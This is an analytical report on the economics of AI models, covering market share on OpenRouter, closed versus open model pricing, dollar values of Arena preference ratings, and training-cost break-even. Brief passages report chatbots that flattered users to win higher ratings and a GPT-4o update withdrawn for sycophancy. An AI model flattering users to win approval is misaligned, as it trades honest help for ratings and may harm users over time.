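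Leading models also lose market share quickly. A typical frontier version's share of OpenRouter revenue halved in 12 weeks, and about 4% of that share remained after a year. Newer models from rival developers took about four-fifths of the lost share.

That seems to conflict with Demirer and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had little effect on models from OpenAI and Google. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* similarly concludes from research by Fradkin and his coauthors that demand for new models rarely comes from other developers' users.

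Both findings can be true in a fast-growing market. Demirer and colleagues counted tokens for about 20 days on either side of a release, while Zhang and colleagues followed shares for a year in which revenue on the platform grew about twelvefold. If a model earns $50 in a $100 market and still earns $50 when the market reaches $1,200, its share falls from 50% to 4% even if it loses no customers. Among frontier versions still on sale after a year, the typical version's dollar revenue had fallen by only 8%. A falling market share is therefore weak evidence that existing customers have switched to a model they like better.

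### Why buyers keep paying for closed models

Nagle and Yue found that closed models processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025 and earned about 96% of the revenue, at roughly six times the price of open models. If buyers cared only about price and measured quality, open models should have had most of the market. Demirer and colleagues put the open models' share at its peak that summer below 30% in one passage and at 45% in another, but closed models had the larger share on either figure.

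One example is GPT-4.1, which cost $2.00 per million input tokens. Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B cost $0.18 and scored higher on graduate-level science and on programming, but GPT-4.1 was used orders of magnitude more. Arena's voters also seem to prefer the Qwen model, whose July 2025 instruct version ranked 136th on the November 2026 leaderboard, while GPT-4.1 ranked 152nd.

Nagle and Yue estimated how much buyers could save by switching from closed to open models. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for a cheaper, higher-scoring open model to replace each closed model. They calculated what all the closed model's tokens would have cost on the open one. They repeated this with three benchmarks and with Arena ratings.

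A cheaper open model with a higher Arena rating existed for 94% of the closed models, which accounted for 77% of closed-model tokens. Switching to the highest-rated alternative would have cut the average price by about two-thirds, from $1.79 to $0.56 per million tokens, and raised the average rating from 1,372 to 1,426. That 54-point gain is modest and implies that voters would prefer the alternative in about 58 of 100 comparisons.

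Across the scores and ways of choosing a replacement, the median saving was 70.6% of OpenRouter's revenue. Nagle and Yue applied that percentage to the whole market for paid model access, which they put at $35.1 billion in 2025, to estimate possible savings of $24.8 billion. This assumes that OpenRouter's customers are typical. The researchers think these customers are unusually willing to try open models, in which case other buyers could save more.

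The estimate of market size is a bigger problem. It is based on two figures from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which Nagle and Yue interpret as $3.5 billion spent in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. They assume exponential growth, which adds $26.7 billion in the second half. Their alternative growth curves give totals of $21.2 billion and $24.9 billion for the year, which would reduce the savings to about $15 billion or $18 billion. Two other methods, based on Google's token counts and OpenAI's revenue, give larger estimates of $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion.

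Demirer and colleagues describe the Menlo figures differently. In their account, spending stood at $3.5 billion when 2025 began and had reached $8.4 billion halfway through the year. If these are annual rates of spending, and growth continued at the same pace, the total for 2025 would be only about $9.5 billion and the savings about $6.7 billion. The $24.8 billion estimate is therefore very rough, even if the 70.6% figure is right.

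The percentage is also uncertain because the calculation assumes both models use the same number of tokens. If an open model costs 70% less per token but uses twice as many tokens to reason through a problem, the saving is only 40%. Nagle and Yue point out that some buyers could also have saved money by moving to a newer closed model, so not all of the savings depend on open models.

Nagle and Yue list possible reasons why buyers stay with closed models but do not test these explanations. For programming, the most convincing is that closed models have strengths that the scores do not measure. A science exam or a vote on a chat answer shows little about how well a model handles a long coding session. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, is far from Arena's frontier for everyday chat but leads the site's Coding Index, so a programmer may have good reason to pay for it. OpenRouter's customers also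 respond most strongly to capability when choosing models for programming, so they would be unlikely to ignore a better and cheaper one for long.

Customers on OpenRouter can probably switch models fairly easily, since the change takes little technical work and the leading models lose share within months. Switching may be harder for customers who have adjusted their instructions and tests to one model. Demirer and colleagues found that demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained substantial after the release of Claude 4 Sonnet, which had better benchmark scores and nearly the same price. Some customers may have avoided the work of switching, and others may have preferred the older model. Switching is also harder for large companies that must repeat security and legal reviews, but OpenRouter's data mostly exclude them.

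Reliability could also justify a higher price. Companies that sell access to open models differ greatly in speed, and in Demirer and colleagues' data, about 14% of sellers were more than five times as fast as the slowest seller of the same model. A seller can also limit how much text the model accepts or run it with less precise arithmetic, so a customer may not get the quality that the benchmark measured. Customers usually get a closed model from its developer or an official partner, so they also have someone to hold responsible.

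Brand is the hardest explanation to test, because a good reputation can reflect real quality. An employee may find it easier to defend buying from OpenAI or Google than from an unfamiliar company. Nagle and Yue met organizations that believed a Chinese model would send their data abroad even if they ran it on their own computers. Lisk found that a price change moved demand between two open products, or between two closed ones, about 15 times more strongly than between an open product and a closed one. Distrust of open models could explain this, but so could a real difference in what the two types do well.

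### Whether a higher rating wins customers

None of these studies isolates the effect of an Arena rating on market share. Lisk includes the rating in the analysis but doesn't report how strongly it affects demand. Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of quality, but they use benchmark scores rather than Arena ratings.

Nagle and Yue compared Arena ratings with usage for 98 models in July 2025, adjusting for price and whether the model was open. They included both the rating for all prompts and the rating for English prompts. These ratings are so similar that neither estimate means much alone, but we can add the two estimates together. A model one standard deviation higher on both ratings had about 4.8 times the usage. When they also adjusted for benchmark scores, which reduced the sample to 82 models, the figure fell to 2.3 times.

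This is consistent with capability explaining much of the link between ratings and usage, but the estimates are very imprecise and the two groups of models differ. Well-known developers may also have higher ratings and more customers for other reasons, such as larger sales teams or better tools for programmers.

A model's rating could be related to its sales in two ways. Customers might choose the model because it ranks high on the leaderboard, or they might never look at the leaderboard but like the same things voters like. A developer that improves its model's answers could benefit in both ways, but one that tunes a special version for Arena and sells a different one could benefit only from the high ranking, and probably only until customers noticed the difference.

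Arena's rule changes could help researchers separate the two. When the site made style control its default in May 2025, some models moved up or down although their answers stayed the same. If the models that moved up then gained customers compared with those that moved down, the published rating would be the likely reason.

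## What preferred answers are worth in money

Most people use chatbots for free, so their spending is a poor measure of how much they value better answers. Arena's votes don't measure this either, because voters give up nothing by choosing one answer over the other.

### The missing price

Economists can turn choices into dollars if price is one of the things that differ between the options. Suppose that a person's utility from a chatbot subscription is

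utility = quality − λ × monthly price + random variation

where λ is the utility lost for each extra dollar. An improvement in quality is then worth

value in dollars = gain in quality / λ

On Arena's scale, a 100-point lead is 0.58 units of utility. That lead is worth about $11.50 a month if λ, the utility of an extra dollar a month, is 0.05, and $1.15 a month if λ is 0.5. The leading model is expected to win 64 of 100 battles in either case, because both answers in a battle are free, so we can't use votes to determine which value is right.

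For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each user made six choices between hypothetical subscription plans that differed in monthly price and in how the provider handled conversations. Users valued a promise that no human would review their conversations as much as an $11.20 cut in the monthly price.

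We can't apply λ from Zou's experiment to Arena ratings, because the two use different units. Both measure utility relative to the random variation in people's choices, and the amount of variation is probably different when people vote on two answers to one prompt than when they choose between subscriptions.

### From votes to dollars

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, uses a dollar figure from a survey in place of the missing price. Caoui first estimates the utility of each answer from Arena votes cast in 2024 and 2025, using a choice model much like the one Fradkin and colleagues used. Votes for "both are bad" set the zero point, so an answer with zero utility is one the average voter would find barely acceptable.

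Caoui then extends the analysis from individual answers to whole models. People choose a chatbot before they see its answer, so Caoui assumes they expect the length, tone and formatting typical of that model for that kind of request. Caoui also weights the requests to match the topics people raise with ChatGPT, because Arena's visitors ask for programming help more often than most people do. On ChatGPT, practical guidance and writing each make up almost a third of requests, and programming about 5%.

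The next step is to value everything on the market at once. If δ is the utility a person expects from each model, the expected utility of being able to choose among them is

surplus = ln(Σ e^δ) + 0.577

Caoui averages this over many simulated people and prompts, once for 11 models available in July 2024 and once for 22 available in July 2025. If people pick the best model for every prompt, the average rises from 4.60 units to 6.35, or 38%. If they use one company's models for everything, it rises from 3.38 to 5.21, or 54%. Real behavior is probably between these two cases, since Zou found that about 43% of users deliberately use different assistants for different tasks.

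Caoui's last step is to convert the surplus into dollars, using a survey that put the average value of AI tools to an American user at $98 a month. Caoui treats this as the value of the July 2024 surplus, so a 38% increase is worth $37.40 per user per month and a 54% increase is worth $52.90.

To find out how much of the gain came from more intelligent models, Caoui gave the 2025 models the average style of the 2024 models and recalculated the surplus. About 61% of the gain remained, or 58% for people who stay with one company. Caoui attributes this part to intelligence, which covers benchmark scores, the ability to reason before answering and how much text a model can take in. The rest came from changes in tone, readability and formatting. The table shows the results for people who pick the best model for each prompt.

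| Type of request | Growth in surplus | Share attributed to intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 35% | 71% |
| Mathematics | 45% | 68% |
| Writing | 35% | 65% |
| Information seeking | 40% | 60% |
| Casual conversation | 40% | 57% |
| Practical guidance | 39% | 56% |

The pattern is plausible, since a friendly tone adds little value to a program that doesn't run. For at least half of the prompts about writing, casual conversation or information, voters even liked models with higher coding scores slightly less, after adjusting for the models' scores on tests of knowledge.

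The 61% share could be too high or too low. Caoui counts length as style, but a longer answer may also be more complete, in which case the share is too low. The draft describes a check that counts length as intelligence instead, but does not give the results.

The formula also gives a higher surplus when there are more models to choose from, which could make the share too high. If the 22 models of 2025 had been two copies of each of the 11 models from 2024, the surplus would still have risen by ln 2, or 0.69 units, because each extra model is another chance of an answer that happens to suit the user. That is about 40% of the total gain of 1.75 units, and about two-thirds of the 1.06 units that Caoui attributes to intelligence, which include the effect of new models entering the market. People do benefit from variety, but few would compare 22 models before every prompt.

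### How far the dollars depend on the survey

The $98 comes from research by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, but the measurement date is unclear. Collis's *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* dates the survey to the end of 2024, while a later paper by both researchers gives $98 as the figure for July 2025. If the later date is right, the $98 already includes the improvement that Caoui is trying to value, and the calculation should work backward from it.

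The percentage gain also depends on whether the two zero points match. The survey compared having AI tools with having none, while the zero in Caoui's model is an answer that voters find barely acceptable. Someone without a chatbot could still use a search engine or ask a friend, which might be better or worse than a barely acceptable answer. If the starting surplus is smaller, the same 1.75 units is a larger percentage gain.

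The table shows what happens to the monthly gain if we change these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Best model for each prompt | One company for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Caoui's calculation | $37 | $53 |
| The $98 applies to July 2025 | $27 | $34 |
| Life without AI is one unit worse than Caoui's zero | $31 | $41 |
| Life without AI is one unit better than Caoui's zero | $48 | $75 |
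| The survey's median of $3.39 replaces its mean | $1.30 | $1.80 |

Every row uses the same votes. Changing the date or the zero point moves the estimate by up to about 40%, while replacing the mean with the median makes it 29 times smaller. Calculating a national total requires the mean, but the median better describes the typical user. It shows that most people gained much less than $37 a month.

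### What people would accept to give up AI

The later paper, *What is Generative AI Worth?* by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), came out of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. The researchers asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month if they were paid to. Each person was shown one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random, and answered yes or no.

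Willingness to accept is the least money a person would take to go without something. It suits products that people already have, but it usually gives higher figures than willingness to pay. A student might refuse $100 to give up ChatGPT for a month and still be unable to spend $100 on it.

The average monthly valuation rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, and the median rose from $3.40 to $11.40, though the paper also gives the earlier median as $2.27 in two places. The researchers multiplied each average by 12 months and by the estimated number of adult users, which grew from 99 million to 115 million. The resulting annual total rose from $116 billion to $172 billion. Higher valuations account for about $31 billion of the increase, the larger number of users for $19 billion, and the combination of the two for the other $5 billion.

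Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the average by fitting a curve to the yes and no answers. We can write it as

share who refuse an offer = 1 / (1 + (offer / median)^b)

The average is the area under this curve up to $500. A curve that matches the reported 2026 average and median has a b of about 0.41. On that curve, half of users would give up AI for about $11, but 29% would refuse $100. Those 29% account for more than 90% of the total value. A few users who depend on AI therefore raise the average far above what a typical user would accept.

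A low b also makes the average depend heavily on the $500 limit. Raising the limit to $1,000 would increase the average from $124.50 to about $200, and removing it would make the average infinite. The researchers call their limit conservative because 12% of respondents refused even $500. But the curve implies that about 18% would refuse $500, so the curve may exaggerate how many people have very high valuations. The $172 billion estimate is therefore better evidence that the total is large than of its exact size.

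The payments were hypothetical, which can bias the answers either way. People often overstate values when no money changes hands. For Facebook, however, Collis reports that valuations were 3.5 times as high when researchers actually carried out the exchange. That multiple may not apply to chatbots.

The bigger limitation for judging preference ratings is that the survey question was about losing every AI tool. Suppose someone values their favorite chatbot at $60 a month and the next best at $57. They would want $60 a month to give up both but only $3 to give up the favorite, because they could switch to the other. The survey measures the $60, but the value of a preferred model is closer to the $3.

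In their survey, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in valuations between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, or between people who used one tool and people who used several, after adjusting for other differences. How often people used AI mattered much more. The median valuation for regular users was about $37 a month higher than for infrequent users.

Better models may have caused some of the rise in valuations, but people also had eight more months to find uses for AI and build it into their work. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports the next survey and estimates the total at $183 billion in July 2026. Value per user had fallen slightly since March even though models kept improving, which makes a simple link to model quality look less likely. New users who value AI less than existing ones could have lowered the average, so the fall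 doesn't prove that the improvements were worthless.

Developers receive very little of this value. In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans gained $97 billion from generative AI in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together earned about $7 billion from it in the United States.

### What people bid for better answers

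A more direct way to value a preferred answer is to ask the people who prefer it what they would pay. Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, showed 117 American users unlabelled answers from Gemini 3.0 Pro, Grok 4.1, Claude 4.5 Opus and ChatGPT 5.1. The tasks were to explain opportunity cost to a beginner, draft an email asking a manager for a meeting, and help choose between two holidays. Participants rated the answers for clarity, tone, conciseness, prose quality and originality, then chose one model and bid up to $15 for premium access to it.

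The bidding method gave people a reason to bid exactly what access was worth to them. After a person bid, a computer drew a random price. If the bid was at least that high, the person bought at the random price, and otherwise they bought nothing. Suppose access is worth $6 to you. If you bid $9, you might have to pay $8, and if you bid $4, you might miss a chance to buy at $5.

The average bid was $6.70, and 13% of participants bid nothing. Karim combined prose quality and originality into an aesthetic score on a seven-point scale. Each extra point was associated with a bid 52 cents higher, but the standard error was 65 cents, so the association was not statistically significant. Karim concludes that users expect good style and will not pay extra for it.

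The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval runs from 76 cents lower to $1.79 higher per point, and $1.79 is more than a quarter of the average bid. A study with this standard error would reliably detect only effects of about $1.80 or more. Higher scores for clarity, tone and conciseness did not significantly raise bids either. If we took both results at face value, we would conclude that people pay nothing extra for clarity or elegance.

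Karim also never charged participants for their bids or gave them the subscriptions, so they faced no penalty for bidding carelessly. Random errors in the bids make a real effect harder to detect, and Karim accepts that they could have pushed the estimate toward zero.

Another weakness of the design is that each person made a single bid, for the model they had already chosen, so the analysis compares bids from different people. A generous rater with little money might give a model 7 out of 7 and bid $2, while a harsh rater with a high income gives 5 and bids $10. To learn what a better answer is worth, we need to know how much more the same person would bid for a model they like better.

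Some results for smaller groups were statistically significant. Among the roughly 20 people who chose ChatGPT, each extra aesthetic point was associated with a bid $3.77 higher, and there was also an effect among people with low bids. Karim suggests that people regard ChatGPT's style as a luxury. With so few people and several groups tested, chance is at least as good an explanation.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison that Karim's design lacks. In September 2025, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four unnamed chatbots side by side, rated each from 0 to 100, and bid up to $10 for a week's access to each. One chatbot was a standard version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The researchers had fine-tuned two others on ratings collected two years earlier, one of them adjusted for each participant's own ratings. The fourth had a description of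 the user in its instructions.

The individually adjusted chatbot scored 5.8 points higher than the standard one, and people bid 43 cents a week more for it. The other fine-tuned chatbot scored 4.3 points higher and drew bids 33 cents higher. The one that received a description scored 3.6 points lower and drew bids 22 cents lower. In each case, one rating point corresponded to a difference of 6 to 8 cents a week. Unlike Karim's result, all three differences in bids were statistically significant, probably because the study compared each person's bids for different models and collected far more bids.

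These bids were hypothetical too. Participants had also just rated the same four chatbots, and some may have bid more for their favorite to be consistent. Someone who sees one subscription at one price might be less attentive to small differences in quality than these participants were. Still, the experiment is good evidence that preference has some monetary value.

Willingness to pay more for a chatbot doesn't prove that it is more useful. The fine-tuned chatbots gave longer and more specific answers, but they also flattered users more and acted more like friends. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more flattery, even after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. Part of the extra 43 cents may therefore be for qualities that could harm users over time.

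### The value of a small improvement

These results give a rough estimate that a 30-point gain on Arena would be worth around 60 cents a month to a user. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the odds of ranking the best-liked chatbot first were 1.7 times those for the standard one, which corresponds to a lead of about 92 points on Arena's scale. A premium of 43 cents a week is $1.86 a month, or about two cents per point.

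Caoui's calculation gives a wider range. If 4.60 units of surplus are worth $98, each unit is worth about $21 a month. Assuming these units are equivalent to Arena's, a 30-point improvement in every model would be worth about $3.70. If only one model improved, and it was the best choice for a tenth of a person's prompts, the gain would be about 40 cents. For someone who uses a single company's models, a 30-point improvement in all of them would be worth about $5. A 30-point improvement in every model would be worth only 13 cents with the median of $3.39 instead of $98.

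The estimate of 60 cents is more convincing because it comes from people comparing models directly and does not depend on how much money they would want in exchange for giving up AI altogether. It could still be wrong by a large factor, because the chatbots were small and already old, the money was hypothetical, and people with free access to ChatGPT had little reason to bid much for a weaker model. Someone who uses AI all day for work might value the same improvement at many times the average. For an ordinary user, though, the evidence suggests the improvement is worth between a few cents and a few dollars a month, a small part of what access to AI is worth.

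Real subscriptions don't follow preference ratings in any simple way either. Google had the two highest-rated models on Arena in November 2026, but in Zou's survey that June, only 12% of Gemini's users paid for it themselves, compared with 25% of ChatGPT's and 23% of Claude's. Google's models may have ranked lower in June, and people can subscribe for features unrelated to answer quality. Gemini's free version may also be good enough that many users who like it see no reason to pay.

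## Whether rating gains repay the cost of training

A developer that wants a higher rating can train a larger model, but each further gain tends to cost more than the last. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, studied 38 models and compared Arena ratings with the compute used for pre-training. They kept only the frontier models, meaning those for which no model trained with less compute had a higher rating, and fitted a straight line:

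rating = a + b × log₁₀(training compute)

Here b is the number of points gained each time compute rises tenfold. The line accounted for at least 91% of the variation in the frontier models' ratings (R² ≥ 0.91).

Because the formula uses the logarithm of compute, a developer has to multiply its compute by the same factor, 10^(g/b), for every g points it gains. Two models in the paper give a rough estimate of b. Meta trained the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the larger one needed about ten times the compute. The smaller model was rated 1,037 and the larger 1,093, so b is roughly 56.

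The table shows what successive gains would cost a developer whose current model cost $1 billion to train, if cost rises in proportion to compute. The first row uses the Llama figure, and the other two assume that the same increase in compute adds more points.

| Points per tenfold increase in compute | Cost of a model 30 points better | 60 points better | 90 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | $3.4 billion | $11.8 billion | $40 billion |
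| 100 | $2.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $7.9 billion |
| 200 | $1.4 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.8 billion |

Actual training costs should rise more slowly, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. Benchmark scores follow a similar pattern. Epoch AI found that among models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mostly from 2023 and 2024, scores on the GPQA Diamond science test rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

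The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because keeping only frontier models guarantees that ratings never fall as compute rises, and a few points that follow this pattern will usually lie close to a straight line.

In a harder test, Pimpale and colleagues fitted six forecasting methods to older models and used them to predict the benchmark scores of newer ones. The worst method predicted a model's rating from compute, then its score from that rating. Its typical error was about 20 percentage points, compared with 12 for predicting scores directly from compute and 9.5 for a method that used release dates and ratings. Compute alone was therefore probably a poor guide to a new model's rating. The compute figures also left out post-training and the reasoning a model does before it answers, both of which have since become more important.

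### The forecast for 2026

Developers now rarely disclose training compute, but release dates are public. Pimpale and colleagues' line for release dates is

rating = 159.42 × year − 321,514.88

The line gives a rating of about 1,612 for 22 November 2026. Arena rated the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 1,527 that day, 85 points lower. The line had reached that level in May. A model on the line would be expected to win 62 of 100 battles against Carbon.

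It is tempting to conclude that progress has slowed, but earlier models missed the line in the other direction.

| Model and date | Rating on the line | Arena rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1,024 | 1,201 | +177 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mid-2025 | 1,384 | 1,455 | +71 |
| GPT-5 (high), August 2025 | 1,406 | 1,442 | +36 |
| Leader on 22 November 2026 | 1,612 | 1,527 | −85 |

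We would see this pattern if the best models had started well above the line and had always improved more slowly than the line rises. GPT-4's rating on the current leaderboard is probably close to 1,300, so the top rating has risen by about 230 points in a little over three and a half years, or just over 60 points a year. Between October 2025 and November 2026 it rose from 1,451 to 1,527, which is about 70 points a year. These rough figures show no slowdown. The forecast of 159 points a year was too high for the best models.

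This may be because the 38 models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tests models that anyone can download. The first open models were far behind GPT-4 and caught up quickly, so a line fitted to them would rise faster than the ratings of the best closed models.

Changes in Arena's method could also have affected the result, and Pimpale and colleagues warned that the whole pool of ratings might shift. Style control, the default since May 2025, can narrow the gaps between models, but it can't be the main reason for the later shortfall because GPT-5 was still above the line that August. Arena has since changed how it filters votes and added battles from ordinary chats. Fitting all the votes with the early 2025 method would show how much these changes mattered, but outsiders can't do this because Arena releases only a fraction of its data.

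Easy prompts also limit how far ratings can rise. If two models do equally well on 90% of prompts, the newer one will lead by only 35 points even if it wins every comparison on the rest. More training cannot increase that lead unless voters ask harder questions or find something else to like about the newer model's answers.

Other measures of progress have risen much faster. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models that do not reason before answering. At 14 points a year from o1-mini's score of 137, the record would have been about 167 in November 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174.

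METR measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have grown about twelvefold during the 13 months in which Arena's top rating rose by 76 points. A developer that judged its training by chat votes alone would therefore miss most of what the training achieved.

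### A break-even calculation

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a training run and its new model is rated 30 points above the old one. To work out how many answers it would take to recover the money, we need some assumptions:

- **Cost:** the run costs $1 billion, and the new model costs no more to operate than the old one.
- **Preference:** users are like Arena's voters, so they would prefer the new model's answer 54.3% of the time and the old model's 45.7% of the time, with ties split evenly. That is a net gain of 8.6 better answers per 100.
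- **Value:** each net better answer is worth one cent to the user.
- **Margin:** the developer collects that whole cent as extra profit.
- **Duration:** the lead lasts until the run has paid for itself.

The number of answers needed is

answers = training cost / (0.086 × value of a better answer × share the developer keeps)

With these assumptions, the number is about 1.2 trillion questions. A service with 500 million users who each ask six questions a day would take about 13 months to reach it.

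The value and margin assumptions are guesses, and the result depends heavily on both. Developers also keep only a small part of the value they create, and rivals keep improving their models. In the next table, the developer keeps a fifth of the value, and its lead lasts either a year or 12 weeks. A leading model's share of OpenRouter revenue typically halved in 12 weeks.

| Value of a better answer | Share the developer keeps | Answers needed | Answers a day, if the lead lasts a year | Answers a day, if it lasts 12 weeks |
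|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | all | 1.2 trillion | 3.2 billion | 14 billion |
| 1 cent | one-fifth | 5.8 trillion | 16 billion | 69 billion |
| 10 cents | one-fifth | 580 billion | 1.6 billion | 6.9 billion |
| $1 | one-fifth | 58 billion | 160 million | 690 million |

For casual questions worth a cent each, training looks like a bad investment unless the developer has an enormous audience and a lasting lead. It looks much better for professional work, where a better answer might save several minutes. But a 30-point rating gain in everyday chat may not mean 8.6 more good answers per 100 in professional work, where the number could be much higher or close to zero.

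For consumers, our earlier rough estimate was that 30 points are worth 60 cents a month to a user. At that rate, the developer would need about 140 million users to recover $1 billion in a year if it collected all of that value, or about 700 million if it collected a fifth.

Both calculations compare the new model with the developer's own old one. In a competitive market, a developer that doesn't train a new model often falls behind. Suppose two companies have equally rated models, and one of them gains 30 points. The other company's model now wins only 46% of battles between the two, and the company may lose customers, so its own training run could be worthwhile even if it only restores the tie. If each company spends $1 billion and gains 30 points, their users get better answers, but neither company gains an advantage that would let it charge more.

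### What developers spend and earn

No large developer publishes each model's cost alongside its revenue. The best recent figures are for whole companies, and they show that revenue can grow fast enough to cover very large research costs, at least for a while.

OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, on reported revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic's operating loss that year was more than $8 billion, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*.

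Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in an S-1, the document that American companies file before they sell shares to the public. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic officially lost $80 billion, but most of that was a non-cash change in the value of convertible notes. Without this and several other non-cash items, such as pay in shares, it made an operating profit of $1.62 billion.

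The next table compares revenue with compute. The revenue figures come from Williams (2026), *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, which took the third-quarter number from media reports. The first-quarter compute figure is the half-year total minus the second quarter. The third-quarter compute figure comes from Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* and also covers infrastructure, so it may not be strictly comparable.

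| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.10 |
| Third | $16.8 billion | almost $10 billion | about $1.70 |

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, more than half of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Research and development includes experiments and failed attempts as well as final training runs, so developing a better model costs more than its final training run.

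These accounts allow a second break-even estimate. If serving customers took less than a third of the $8.9 billion, each dollar of revenue required less than 18 cents of compute. A $1 billion training run would then pay for itself if it brought in about $1.2 billion of extra revenue, or 7.5% of Anthropic's revenue in those six months. Extra sales also bring other costs, such as support and sales staff. If only half of each extra dollar remained after all these costs, the run would have to bring in $2 billion, or about 12% of the six-month revenue.

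That is a much lower threshold than a trillion chat answers, because business customers pay far more than a cent for better work. But nobody has shown that 30 Arena points raise a company's revenue by 7% or 12%. The link may be weak, judging by Anthropic's third quarter, when revenue grew by 45%, after 147% in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models did poorly in practical use compared with rivals', and says people disliked Claude Opus 4.7 and two later versions. Yet Arena's voters rate Opus 4.7 only two points below Opus 4.6. If Mowshowitz is right, customers cared about differences that hardly affect chat votes. Mowshowitz also mentions a possible seasonal dip and concerns about data retention, so model quality may not be the main cause.

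Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to You, who estimates that its spending is quadrupling every year and OpenAI's is tripling. When spending quadruples annually, each year's bill is about three times the total of all earlier years. At the Llama 2 rate of 56 points per tenfold increase, quadrupling training compute would add about 34 points.

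### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest chat model so far. The company has not published the training cost, but the model was expensive to run. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o.

People preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o by a modest margin. In OpenAI's own tests, they chose it for 57% of everyday queries and 63% of professional ones. Those shares correspond to leads of about 49 and 94 points on Arena's scale.

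A 200-token question and an 800-token answer cost customers 13.5 cents with GPT-4.5 and 0.85 cents with GPT-4o, so 100 such exchanges cost $12.65 more with GPT-4.5. For that extra money, customers got a net gain of 14 preferred answers on everyday queries, at about 90 cents each, and 26 on professional queries, at about 48 cents each. Someone drafting an important proposal might pay 48 cents for a better answer, but few people would pay 90 cents for a slightly better answer to an everyday question. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers in July 2025, less than five months after its release.

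A cheaper model, ChatGPT-4o, soon came close to GPT-4.5 in the votes. Its late March 2025 version is only five places below GPT-4.5 on the November 2026 leaderboard, while the original GPT-4o, from May 2024, is another 135 places down. OpenAI hasn't said exactly how it improved GPT-4o over those ten months, but further post-training is the most likely explanation. Some of the gain may have come from a more agreeable tone, since only a month later OpenAI released the update that it withdrew for sycophancy.

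GPT-4.5 may still have been a good investment. OpenAI may have learned things from training it that helped with later models, or used its answers as training data. Its sales and rating wouldn't reflect any such benefits.

### Cheaper ways to gain points

A developer that only wants a higher rating has better options than a huge training run. It can tune an existing model for conversation, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-4o, or test many versions and release the most popular one. In the earlier example with 27 versions, choosing the best one produced a real gain of 38 points, more than the $1 billion run produces here. Larger budgets also don't guarantee better tuning. In *RSI Arena*, the share of its budget that an AI agent used did not predict how highly people rated its chatbot.

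Llama models show how much post-training can raise ratings. By Epoch AI's estimates, Meta used almost five times as much compute to pre-train the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as it used for the 70-billion one. Arena's leaderboard lists the larger model at two numerical precisions, ranked 252nd and 255th, and the 70-billion model is 300th. Llama 3.3, a later model with 70 billion parameters, is 274th. NVIDIA shrank Llama 3.3 to 49 billion parameters and trained it further. The second version of NVIDIA's model is 241st, slightly ahead of the 405-billion model. The differences in rating are probably small, but a much smaller model at least matched the 405-billion one without a new pre-training run as large as that model's.

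Rivals can benefit from the same shortcuts, which makes a lead hard to keep. Cheap models such as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro are already close to the leaders, so a buyer who cares only about everyday chat has little reason to pay extra.

Some cheap models exist only because a developer first trained an expensive one. Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash partly to imitate the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro (a technique called distillation), and Epoch AI notes that Flash's training therefore implicitly includes the compute used for Pro. The September 2024 version of Flash scored 49% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 58% for Pro. For a company that sells a family of models, the return on a large training run includes sales of the smaller models distilled from it. Comparing the large model's cost only with its own rating would understate that return.

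### Returns that chat votes miss

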